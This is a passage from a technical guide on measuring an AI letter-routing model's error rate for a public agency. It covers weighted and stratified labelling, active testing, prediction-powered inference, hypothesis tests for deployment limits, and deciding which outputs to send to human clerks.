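Labelling only suspicious outputs overstates the error rate, though it avoids reading the correctly routed letters that make up about 92 of every 100 in a random sample. In the audit sample, 57% of the flagged letters were wrong, so labelling only flagged letters would give an error rate of about 57%, when the true rate is near 8%.

This mistake is called selection bias. The 57% is a fair estimate for flagged letters, but they make up only a tenth of the pool. The agency can still concentrate on suspicious letters if it also labels some of the others and records each letter's probability of being selected.

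### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

Suppose the agency randomly draws 108 flagged letters and 292 unflagged ones, and people find that 62 of the 108 and 7 of the 292 are wrong.

| | Letters in the pool | Labelled | Wrong | Letters each label stands for | Estimated wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 108 | 62 | 18.5 | 1,148 |
| Not flagged | 18,000 | 292 | 7 | 61.6 | 432 |

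The total is 1,580 wrong letters, or 7.9% of the pool. Ignoring the weights and counting 69 errors in 400 labels would give 17%.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952. If y is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, π is the probability of selecting that output, and N is the size of the pool:

error rate = (sum of y/π over the labelled outputs) / N

An output enters the sum with probability π and then contributes y/π, so its average contribution over repeated samples is π × y/π, which is y. These averages add up to the true number of errors in the pool, whatever probabilities the agency chose. The formula fails if some outputs had no chance of selection, because their errors can never enter the sum. It also fails if nobody knows the probabilities, for example because staff picked letters that looked interesting.

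The agency also needs to apply the weights to anything else it calculates from such a sample. The judge flagged 62 of the 69 wrong letters in this sample, an unweighted TPR of 90%. With the weights, the TPR is 1,148 out of 1,580, or 73%.

### How to divide the labels between groups

The numbers 108 and 292 come from a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys that sample separately from several groups, or strata. If W is a group's share of the pool, p its error rate and n the number of labels it gets:

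variance of the estimate = sum over the groups of W² × p(1 − p) / n

One extra label in a group lowers that group's term by about W² × p(1 − p) / n². If this reduction were larger for flagged letters than for unflagged ones, moving a label to the flagged group would lower the total. At the best division the reductions are equal, so W√(p(1 − p)) / n is the same for every group. Each group's labels should therefore be proportional to:

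number of outputs in the group × √(p(1 − p))

The square root is largest when half of a group's outputs are wrong, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. In the agency's case, 57% of flagged letters are wrong, which gives 0.495, and 2.2% of unflagged letters are wrong, which gives 0.148. Multiplying these by the group sizes, 2,000 and 18,000, gives about 990 and 2,660, so flagged letters should get 27% of the labels, or 108 out of 400. Most of the labels go to unflagged letters because there are nine times as many of them and they contain about a quarter of the errors.

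This plan gives a standard error of about 0.9 points. Dividing the labels in proportion to the size of the groups, 40 and 360, would give 1.05, nearly the same as PPI with the best λ, and would therefore need about a third more labels to match this plan. The plan's 400 labels are about as informative as 850 chosen at random and used without a judge. Adding PPI would not help, because the judge gives every letter in a group the same verdict.

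### When the guesses behind the plan are wrong

Neyman's rule uses each group's error rate, which the agency has to guess before it labels anything. Here the guesses come from the earlier audit sample. A team with no earlier labels would first need to label a small random pilot sample. A wrong guess can make the estimate less precise, but doesn't bias it as long as every group gets some labels.

A moderately wrong estimate of the error rate adds little to the standard error. The 2.2% rate for unflagged letters comes from 8 errors in 358 letters, so the true rate could easily be between 1.1% and 4.3%. If it were 4.3%, the ideal plan would label 85 flagged letters instead of 108, but this would reduce the standard error only from 1.17 to 1.16 points.

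Trusting the judge too much loses more precision. Labelling 300 flagged and 100 unflagged letters would give a standard error of 1.36 points, the same as labelling 400 randomly chosen letters without a judge.

Guessing that a group has no errors is worse. When the agency divided its audit sample by the number of requests in each letter, it found no errors among the 288 unflagged letters with a single request. Neyman's rule would then give that group no labels, and the standard error would appear to fall to 0.5 points. But this group makes up 72% of the pool. By the rule of three, about 1% of the group, or 150 letters, could still be wrong, and the plan could never find them. Assuming an error rate of 1% for that group would be safer.

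Uneven sampling can also help find rare severe errors. Suppose a keyword search finds 500 letters that mention children or violence, and they contain 18 of the month's 20 severe errors. Labelling 200 of them would reveal about seven, while a random sample of 400 from the whole pool would probably contain none. But if people then found no severe errors in 200 of the other 19,500 letters, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 290 among those 19,500. The search helps find examples, but it does little to lower the upper bound on severe errors in the whole pool.

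### Labelling to measure a model and labelling to train one

Much of the advice on choosing what to label is about active learning, which picks the examples that will improve a model most. Those examples can be a poor choice for measuring the model. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that active learning avoids cases where the right answer is inherently uncertain, while an evaluation often has to include them. For example, a letter with two equally important requests teaches a model little, but such letters matter for the error rate if the model often gets them wrong. An evaluation also needs an unbiased estimate of the model's errors, which active learning can do without.

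*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing the best of several models by labelling the questions on which the leading candidates disagree most. This can save many labels, but it provides no selection probabilities for estimating the chosen model's error rate.

### Active testing with a surrogate model

Active testing goes further than dividing outputs into groups by giving each output its own probability of selection. It uses a second model, called a surrogate, to estimate how likely each possible answer is to be right. Suppose the surrogate estimates a 70% chance that a letter belongs with housing, but the deployed model sent it to environmental health. The deployed model probably made an error, so active testing gives that letter a high probability of selection.

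Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed this approach in 2021, and Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models. The method draws outputs one at a time without putting them back, so the probabilities change after every draw. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) corrects for this. If the method labels M of N outputs, and q is the probability with which it chose the m-th one from those still unlabelled, that output gets the weight:

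weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

At the m-th draw, N − m + 1 outputs remain, so random sampling selects each with probability q = 1/(N − m + 1), and every weight is 1. When M is small compared with N, an output selected with twice that probability gets a weight of about a half, and one selected with a tenth of that probability gets a weight of about 10. The estimate is the average of the weighted losses.

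Earlier versions retrained the surrogate as new labels came in, which takes a lot of compute with a large model. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples into the surrogate's prompt and did not update the surrogate after that. They found that a small surrogate could guide the evaluation of a model ten times its size. Across four text-classification datasets and up to 400 labels, the typical squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling.

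The reported gains are for estimating log loss, which penalises a confident wrong answer much more than a hesitant one. Log loss varies more between outputs than a right-or-wrong label does, so an agency that only wants an error rate would probably gain less from choosing which outputs to label.

The method did badly in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was the surrogate for a model of the same size on a set of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled, and removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. A confident surrogate rarely selects a mislabelled review, so any it does select gets a large weight, which multiplies a large and mistaken loss. The weaker 7-billion-parameter surrogate did not have this problem on the same data.

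The same thing could happen to the agency. If a labeller marks a correct letter wrong in a random sample of 400, the month's estimated total rises by 50 errors. Under the Neyman plan, it rises by 62 if the judge did not flag the letter. If the agency had selected the letter with a tenth of the usual probability, it would rise by 500. A second reading of the outputs marked wrong therefore matters most for those with large weights.

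### Free-text answers

LURE did much worse on models that write out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. A possible cause was the uncertainty score, which used the surrogate's token probabilities. This kind of score rises when an answer can be worded in many ways, even if its meaning is certain, and it is low for nearly every answer when the model is overconfident.

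But LURE still failed when the researchers replaced that score with semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning. They concluded that LURE's weights were the problem. When the surrogate is sure of an answer and the model under test is not, the method rarely selects that question. If it does, the huge weight lets a single answer dominate the estimate.

Liu and colleagues returned to grouping the questions. A smaller, cheaper surrogate model answers each question ten times. The method puts questions on which all ten answers agree in one group and divides the rest by semantic entropy into four groups of equal size. It then applies a version of Neyman's rule, replacing the unknown error rate in each group with the surrogate's average self-consistency. Because it draws questions at random within each group, questions in the same group have equal weight, and the estimate is unbiased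 however poor the surrogate is.

The researchers also add 0.75 to the square root in Neyman's formula so that no group gets too few labels. The square root is never more than 0.5, so they never label one group at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. The agency is less cautious and plans to label flagged letters at 3.3 times the rate of unflagged ones.

With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same precision.

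| Benchmark | Random sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. A better way of dividing labels between the same groups would add almost nothing. On MMLU-Redux, the method's mean squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, and a perfect division based on the true answers lowered this only to 82.8%. Larger savings would need groups that separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and Liu and colleagues expect open-ended writing to be harder because the grading is noisier.

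### Turning questions into true-or-false statements

Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept the LURE weights but changed the uncertainty score. A model's confidence on one multiple-choice question is hard to compare with its confidence on another because the options differ. They had GPT-4o turn the model's second most likely option into a statement, then asked the model whether the statement was true, so that every question had the same two possible answers.

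The best of nine ways of choosing questions gave about 40% less error than random sampling, averaged over two medical tests and one school science test. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the best method was chosen using the same results, and each result is an average of only ten runs.

Selecting questions by the model's raw uncertainty gave nearly twice the error of random sampling overall, and 4.5 times the error on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The model was often confident and wrong, and this rule seldom selects confident answers.

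The most successful score depends on p, the probability that the model gives to "true":

score = −(ln p + ln(1 − p)) / 2

Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the formula as reducing the weight of deceptively confident answers. The published version does the opposite, because the score is 0.69 when p is 50% and 2.3 when p is 99%. A likelier reason for its success is that the score never gets close to zero, so every question keeps a reasonable chance of selection and no weight becomes very large.

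### Including the cost of the judge

Neyman's rule assumes that the judge has already scored the whole pool. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also count the cost of running the judge, and work out what share of the judged outputs people should label. If D is the share of outputs on which the judge and people disagree, and V is the variance of the human labels, the best fixed rate for original PPI is:

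share to label = √( (cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × D / (V − D) )

For the agency, D is 0.065 and V is 0.074. If each of the judge's verdicts cost one cent and each human label cost three dollars, people should label about 16% of the judged outputs. With 400 labels, the agency would need to run its judge on only 2,500 letters. If the judge disagreed with people on more than about 7.3% of outputs, the agency would do better not to use it.

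Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive an active rule, in which the probability that a person labels an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. If that error is above a certain threshold, a person always labels the output.

The active rule and the fixed rate were both tested on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, with a small model as the cheap judge and a larger model in place of the human labellers. To estimate the win rate to within about 5 points, the active rule needed only about 40% of the budget required with the larger model alone. Most of this saving came from using the cheap judge, since the active rule was only slightly better than the fixed rate. The same was true on a set of answers that people had checked against source documents.

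The active rule had a clearer advantage when the researchers kept only the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for the small model. In the full datasets, the judge's estimated uncertainty varied too little to help much, and it was also inaccurate. A version of the rule that used the judge's actual errors did much better, but that information isn't available in a real evaluation.

With right-or-wrong labels, the active rule can bring only a limited gain, because a judge that is nearly always right makes few errors for the rule to target. A team also needs some labels before it can use the rule, to estimate the quantities in its formula. In these tests, people or the larger model labelled the first 200 outputs for that purpose, unless similar data already existed.

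### Whether a fixed rate is just as good

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed labelling outputs with probability proportional to the model's uncertainty and then correcting with PPI. In practice, their method sets half of each output's probability of being labelled by uncertainty and the other half at a fixed rate. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran an experiment from the earlier paper, using a survey on approval of politicians, and found that a fixed rate alone gave slightly narrower intervals. On three real datasets and one synthetic one, a rule that quickly settled on a fixed rate did about as well as the uncertainty rule.

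Sfyraki and Wang also give a theoretical argument for the fixed rate, but it covers only rules that decide whether to label each output as it arrives, using information from earlier outputs but none about the current one. The labelling probability also can't exceed the budget divided by the number of outputs. The only part of the variance that such a rule can affect is the average squared error of the predictions divided by the labelling probability. This shrinks as the probability rises, so the best rule keeps the probability at its maximum. Sfyraki and Wang show that a standard online-learning procedure settles at this rate.

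This doesn't conflict with Neyman's rule, which uses information about the current letter, namely whether the judge flagged it. Sfyraki and Wang found that such information made little difference in four datasets, but they did not prove that it is useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly found little difference in two of their datasets.

These studies suggest that uneven sampling is worthwhile only if a team can tell in advance where the judge is likely to be wrong. The agency can tell, because its judge is wrong on 43% of the letters it flags and on 2.2% of the rest. A team whose judge seems equally reliable everywhere should label at a fixed rate and use PPI.

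Bad uncertainty scores can make active sampling worse than sampling at a fixed rate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives an example from a survey on a presidential candidate's approval, in which labelling the most uncertain cases gave a smaller effective sample size than random sampling. It proposes estimating how good the scores are and choosing probabilities between those of active and fixed-rate sampling.

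### Intervals that are too narrow

An unbiased estimate can still come with a misleading confidence interval. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared several sampling methods on eight datasets, including one of 142,404 card payments, 223 of them fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, 95% intervals from the three methods that used a model to choose which payments to label contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time. Intervals from random sampling contained it 92% of the time, with or without PPI.

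Wu and colleagues think the model's confident mistakes were part of the cause. The model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods were less likely to select them. A sample that misses these frauds produces an estimate that is too low. It also doesn't show how much the estimate could vary, so the interval is too narrow. This happened even though all three methods gave every payment at least half the usual chance of selection.

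The agency's plan has a milder form of this problem, because nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the seven wrong letters that the judge did not flag. If the sample had happened to contain three such letters instead of seven, the estimate would have been 6.7% instead of 7.9%. Its standard error would have been 0.71 points instead of 0.94, so the lower estimate would have looked more reliable.

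## Deciding whether the error rate is low enough to deploy

The agency's estimates of the model's error rate range from 7.3% to 8.0%. To decide whether to deploy the model, the agency also needs an acceptance limit, which is the highest error rate at which it is willing to deploy. It must then decide how sure it needs to be that the true rate is below that limit.

### Working out a limit from costs

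Suppose a clerk's time costs 80 cents per letter and the model costs 5 cents, so the model saves 75 cents. A misrouted letter costs $15 in extra handling and delay, whoever misrouted it, and the clerks misroute 5% of letters. The model breaks even when its extra errors cost as much as it saves:

limit = error rate of the current process + saving per output / cost of an error

This gives 5% + 0.75/15, or 10%. At that rate the model makes five more errors than the clerks in every 100 letters. Those extra errors cost $75, which is also what the model saves on 100 letters. At an error rate of 8%, the agency would come out ahead by 30 cents a letter, or $6,000 a month.

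The limit depends on estimates of the cost of an error and the clerks' error rate. If an error costs $10, the limit is 12.5%, and if it costs $25, the limit is 8%. If the clerks' error rate came from 20 errors in 400 letters, its 95% interval is 3.3% to 7.6%, which puts the limit anywhere from 8.3% to 12.6%. The agency should settle these figures before it measures the model, because afterwards it will be easy to justify a lower cost per error so that the model passes.

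The calculation also leaves out the fact that the agency keeps the saving while citizens bear much of the delay. If the agency finds this unfair, it could use the clerks' own 5% error rate as the limit. The model would then fail, since even the lower end of the interval from the audit sample is 5.7%.

A limit based on current performance requires measuring how accurately people do the work now. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, calls for such a baseline whenever a system replaces human activity, but describes it as difficult to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. At the least, the same labellers should apply the same rule to the people's answers and the model's, without knowing who or what produced each answer. Without a baseline, the limit can be unreasonable. Beskorovainyi's operators classified 67% of letters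 correctly, so requiring 90% accuracy would have rejected a model that was right 82% of the time and left the work to less accurate people.

Some organisations already record another kind of baseline. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support assistant that must reduce the number of cases passed to staff while keeping complaints and reopened cases below their existing levels. Checking this requires no labelled data, but many errors never lead to a complaint, so these limits work better as a supplement to an error rate than as a replacement.

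### Contracts, laws and official guidance

A contract can set a maximum error rate, but official guidance usually leaves the threshold to the organisation. NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance. It tells organisations to follow existing rules for their sector or, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST's *Manage*, a companion list of suggested actions, recommends documenting how the organisation set its risk tolerance and formally deciding whether to deploy, weighing the risks against the benefits and considering alternatives that don't use AI. NIST is revising the framework that this guidance belongs to. A newer draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

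The European Union's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk, which may not include a letter router. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. According to the text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, developers must test these systems before putting them into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, so organisations should check the current version.

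FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which the maker of an AI-enabled medical device states in advance what it intends to change after approval and how it will check each change. An agency could do the same for new versions of its prompt or model, and decide now which test each version has to pass.

### Turning the limit into a test

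A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence against it is strong. Here, the null hypothesis is that the model's error rate is 10% or more, which is too high to deploy. The agency accepts the model only if its results would be unlikely with an error rate that high.

False acceptance means deploying a model whose error rate is at or above the limit, and false rejection means turning down one whose error rate is below it. The agency fixes the risk of false acceptance at 5%. The power of the test, which is the chance of accepting a good model, depends on the model's error rate and the number of labels.

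If 10% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains 40 errors on average. It contains 29 or fewer 3.6% of the time, and 30 or fewer 5.3% of the time. The agency can therefore accept the model if it finds at most 29 errors. It found 32, so it can't accept the model. The error rate may still be below 10%, but the evidence for that is too weak, since a model with a 10% error rate would make 32 or fewer errors about one time in ten.

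| True error rate | Chance of 29 or fewer errors in 400 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 6% | 87% |
| 7% | 63% |
| 8% | 33% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 12% | 0.1% |

If the true rate is 8%, the agency had a one in three chance of accepting a model that meets its limit. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 1,300 labels, or 65 hours of reading. For a model with an error rate of 6%, about 300 labels would be enough for the same chance. This calculation is worth making before labelling starts, because a test with little power will probably end in rejection whether or not the model meets the limit.

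The choice of null hypothesis matters as much as the limit. Suppose the supplier proposes the opposite test, in which the agency accepts the model unless the sample shows that its error rate is above 10%. If the risk of wrongly rejecting a model exactly at the limit is again set at 5%, the model would pass with up to 50 errors in 400.

If only money mattered, the agency should act on its best estimate of the error rate and deploy the model. Deploying a model with an error rate of 12% would lose the agency $6,000 a month, and rejecting one with an error rate of 8% would forgo the same amount. Requiring stronger evidence that the error rate is low enough makes sense when the main concern is deploying a model that makes too many errors, either because the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision or because deployment is hard to undo.

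### Three tests of the same model

The agency also has the judge's verdicts on 20,000 letters. Feng and colleagues designed a test that uses them. It turns the limit on the error rate into a limit on the flag rate. The earlier equation for the flag rate gives the expected flag rate, F, of a model exactly at the acceptance limit, L:

F = FPR + J × L

For the agency that is 4.9% + 0.70 × 10%, or 11.9%. The observed flag rate has to be lower than this by a margin that allows for sampling error in all three measured rates:

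critical flag rate = F − 1.645 × √( F(1 − F)/N + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/(wrong outputs labelled) + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(right outputs labelled) )

N is the number of outputs judged, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of false acceptance. The square root is 1.3 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the judge. The critical flag rate is therefore 11.9% − 2.1%, or 9.8%. The judge flagged 10.0% of outputs, so the agency again can't accept the model.

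PPI with the best λ gives an estimate of 7.7% with a standard error of 1.07 points. The 95% upper bound is 7.7% + 1.645 × 1.07%, or 9.5%. This is below the limit, so by this test the agency accepts the model. Calculating the bound on the logit scale raises it to 9.7%, which is still low enough. (The earlier interval reached 10.1% because it divided the 5% risk between its two ends.)

| Test | Accept if | Result | Decision | Power if the true rate is 8% |
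|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | at most 29 errors in 400 | 32 | Don't accept | 33% |
| Feng and colleagues' test | flag rate below 9.8% | 10.0% | Don't accept | 29% |
| PPI with the best λ | upper bound below 10% | 9.5% | Accept | 50–60% |

All three tests are valid, and they use the same letters, labels and judge. PPI has the most power, so an agency that chose it in advance could justifiably deploy the model. An agency that planned to count errors and switched to PPI only after finding 32 could not justify deployment this way. If the count had instead passed at 28 and PPI had failed with an upper bound of 10.3%, the agency would presumably have kept the count.

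This kind of choice roughly doubles the risk. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, at least one of the three tests would accept the model about 10% of the time. This is because Feng and colleagues' test uses the labels only to measure the judge, so its result is almost independent of how many errors people found.

Before anyone labels the audit sample, the agency should write down its error-rate limit, its risk of false acceptance, the number of labels and the test. The plan should also cover smaller choices that could change the result, such as whether "either department would do" counts as right. If labelling has already started, the agency can write a plan now and draw a new sample. With PPI and the current judge, about 780 fresh labels would give an 80% chance of accepting a model with a true error rate of 8%.

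### When the judge-based test helps

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for their test to have more power than the human labels alone. With e for the model's true error rate and a large pool, it is:

J² > [ L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/e + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − e) ] / ( e(1 − e) )

The right side compares the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates with the uncertainty in a plain count of errors. At an error rate of 8%, the left side is 0.49 for the agency's judge and the right side is 0.87, so the agency is better off counting errors. With the same TPR, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.8% of correct outputs, instead of 4.9%, to make the test worthwhile. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the judge has to be better when the model makes few errors.

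They tested the method on simulated data and three real datasets. In the simulations they used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, and repeated each test 1,000 times. Two of the datasets, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain online comments and tweets that people had labelled. Small language models classified them, and larger ones judged the classifications. The third, SafeRLHF, contains replies from an older chatbot, Alpaca-7B, that people had marked as safe or unsafe. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

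The risk of false acceptance generally stayed at or below 5%. In a further simulation, it did so even when the judge wrongly flagged most of the correct outputs, though the test then no longer had an advantage over the labels alone. On the real datasets, the judge-based test had considerably more power than the human labels alone when the judge was good, and it also did better when the classifier was poor. PPI usually had more power still, especially with weak judges.

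None of these methods performed nearly as well as a test in which the judge's TPR and FPR are known exactly. Feng and colleagues call the difference the oracle gap. If the agency knew both rates exactly, the critical flag rate would rise from 9.8% to 11.5%, and the observed 10.0% would pass easily. More human labels narrow the gap. Assuming bounds on the TPR and FPR, as in the method by Shen and colleagues, also narrows it, but the risk of false acceptance can exceed 5% if the bounds are wrong.

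Feng and colleagues accept the loss of power compared with PPI because their test shows how the judge's errors affect the decision. This is a fairly weak reason to use their test for the decision, because the agency can calculate the TPR and FPR from the same labels, use them to choose a better judge, and still test the model with PPI.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The paper claims to control false acceptance in finite samples, but the theorem allows a risk of 5% plus terms that shrink only with the square root of the number of labels of each kind. With 32 wrong outputs, those terms could be large, so the simulations are better evidence than the theorem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare or labels are very few.

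Two of their examples show how much the decision can depend on which 25 outputs people label. A tweet classifier had a true error rate of 41%, well above the limit of 30%. In one sample, people found 8 errors, too many to accept the classifier based on the count alone. But the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 correct outputs, which put its estimated FPR at 53% and raised the expected flag rate at the limit to 67%. The actual flag rate was only 45%, so the judge-based test wrongly accepted the classifier. In another sample, people found only 3 errors, and the count wrongly accepted the classifier while the judge-based test did not.

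### Trying several prompts or models

Suppose the agency tests ten prompts, each with a true error rate of 10%, on the same 400 letters. If the prompts made their mistakes independently, there would be a 31% chance that at least one of them passed with 29 errors or fewer. Real prompts make many of the same mistakes, which lowers that chance, but it would still be well above 5%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. Each prompt is then allowed a 0.5% risk of false acceptance, so it can make at most 24 errors and still pass. This works however the prompts' mistakes are related, but it makes good prompts harder to accept. It is usually better to choose the most promising prompt on one set of labelled letters and test only that prompt on a fresh audit sample, which requires no correction. Feng and colleagues give the same advice about choosing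 a judge, and recommend Bonferroni's correction only when the labels have to be reused.

The best prompt may not be good enough to deploy. Arawjo points out that Bonferroni's correction is needlessly strict for comparing prompts on the same items, because the comparisons are closely related. The evalstats package uses less strict corrections and groups prompts into bands whose members are statistically tied. If several prompts tie for first place, the agency can pick the cheapest, but all of them may still have error rates above the limit.

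### Looking at the results more than once

After finding 32 errors in 400 letters, the agency might label 400 more and test again. If it tests after every 400 labels, up to 2,000, and stops as soon as the model passes, the chance of accepting a model with a 10% error rate rises from about one in 20 to about one in eight, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

Planning the looks in advance fixes this. With five planned looks, the agency could allow a 1% risk at each, so it would accept the model after the first 400 labels only if there were at most 26 errors. More refined plans lose less power. Anytime-valid tests, which suit continuous monitoring, don't require a fixed number of looks.

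### Separate limits for severe errors and small groups

The $15 in the agency's calculation is the cost of an ordinary error. If sending a child-protection report to the parks department causes $5,000 of harm, and the clerks never make this mistake, the 75 cents saved per letter would cover only 1.5 such errors in 10,000 letters, or three a month. By the rule of three, the agency would have to label about 20,000 letters, a full month's mail, and find no severe errors to show that the rate is below this.

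The agency can't afford a random sample large enough to show that the error rate is below a limit that low. It would do better to change the system, for example by using a keyword search to send every letter that mentions a child to a clerk, and then to check how many such letters the search misses.

The shortage of labels also makes it hard to check error limits for particular groups. Only 40 letters in the audit sample are in a minority language, and the model made five errors on them. Showing that its error rate for that language is below 10% would require no errors in the 40. Even one error would be too many, because a model with a 10% error rate would make at most one 8% of the time.

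Requiring the model to pass several tests increases the risk of false rejection. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it will pass all three only about half the time. The requirement doesn't increase the risk of false acceptance, unlike testing several prompts and deploying any that passes.

### Acceptance sampling and elusion tests

Manufacturers have long made similar decisions about batches of goods using acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. An inspector draws n items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most c are defective, just as the agency accepts a model with at most 29 errors in 400. The chance of accepting a bad batch is called the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one is called the producer's risk.

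Many standard sampling plans, including those in ISO 2859-1, are designed first to protect the producer, so a batch at the "acceptable quality limit" will usually pass, as in the supplier's proposal to allow 50 errors. The buyer's protection comes largely from stricter inspection after several batches fail. An agency that used such a plan for a single decision would get little of that protection.

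A batch of bolts is also complete when the inspector samples it, but the agency wants to know about letters that nobody has written yet. The agency's test covers only the month it sampled, so applying the result to later months assumes that the letters and the model stay similar. Confusing different kinds of performance is also a common problem in benchmark reports, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

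Lawyers use a different check, called an elusion test, when software classifies millions of documents as relevant or irrelevant to a case. They draw a random sample from the documents the software marked irrelevant and count how many are relevant. The equivalent for the agency is the share of unflagged letters that are wrong. This was 8 out of 358, or 2.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 4%.

A low elusion rate is weak evidence of how many errors the software catches. The agency's judge has an elusion rate of 2.2% but misses a quarter of the wrong letters. If only 1% of all letters were wrong, a judge that never flagged anything would have an elusion rate of 1%. The test is more informative when people handle everything the software flags, because the errors among unflagged letters are then the ones nobody has a chance to correct.

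## Deciding which single outputs to accept and which to send to a person

The agency could not show from its count of errors that the model misroutes fewer than 10% of letters, and the model is almost certainly worse than the clerks, who misroute 5%. But the agency can still use the model's answers that are probably right and have clerks route the other letters.

The judge's flags offer a simple way to do this. If clerks route the 2,000 flagged letters, the model handles the other 18,000. The elusion test gave an error rate of 2.2% for these, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 4.0%, so the model beats the clerks' average on them. (The clerks may also do better than 5% on them, since they are probably the easier ones.)

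### Coverage and the error rate among accepted outputs

Researchers call this selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines its two key quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers itself, here 90%. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. When each output is either right or wrong, this is the error rate among accepted outputs, here 2.2%.

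A yes-or-no judge gives the agency only one way to divide the letters. If the judge instead returns a probability that each output is wrong, and flags the outputs above a certain score, the agency can move that score, called the deferral threshold, to change which letters go to a clerk.

| Share of pool accepted | Accepted letters in the sample | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
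| 25% | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 75% | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 358 | 8 | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 380 | 18 | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 10.6% |

A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate and gives the clerks more work. It doesn't always lower the error rate, because one wrong letter has a very safe score and is still accepted when the agency takes only a quarter of the pool. The upper bound also rises at the strictest threshold, where only 100 labels are left.

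The share of outputs a team can accept at a given error rate depends on the score it uses. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions. With the average log-probability of the answer as the score, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions at an error rate of 10%. When the model checked its own answers instead, it could answer 46.3% at the same error rate. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, self-checking did worse than another probability score, so a team has to compare scores on its own task.

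Costs suggest where to put the threshold. A clerk's time costs 80 cents and a misrouted letter costs $15, so sending a letter to a clerk pays off if:

chance that the model is wrong > chance that the clerk is wrong + 0.80/15

If clerks misroute 5% of letters, that threshold is about 10%. *READY or Not* (2026) traces the optimal rule for rejecting doubtful cases to Chow. The model misroutes 57% of the letters the judge flags and 2.2% of the rest, so the flags divide the letters sensibly. Including the cost of errors and clerks' time, routing every letter by hand costs about $31,000 a month, and using the model for every letter costs about $24,000. Sending only the flagged letters to clerks costs about $9,000, plus the cost of the judge, if clerks misroute 5% of those letters too.

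### Why the best-looking threshold disappoints

Suppose the agency wants at most 2% of accepted letters to be wrong. It compares six thresholds on the sample and picks the one with the highest coverage that meets this limit, which has 75% coverage and an error rate of 1.3%. The true error rate could still be above 2%, because the upper bound is 3.0%. Choosing a threshold this way also favours those where the sample happened to contain few errors.

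Using the upper bounds in the table doesn't fully solve this, because choosing among six bounds raises the risk of a false pass, just as testing several prompts does. For this reason, *I-CALM* (2026), which sets thresholds on a model's stated confidence, doesn't use ordinary intervals to pick a threshold.

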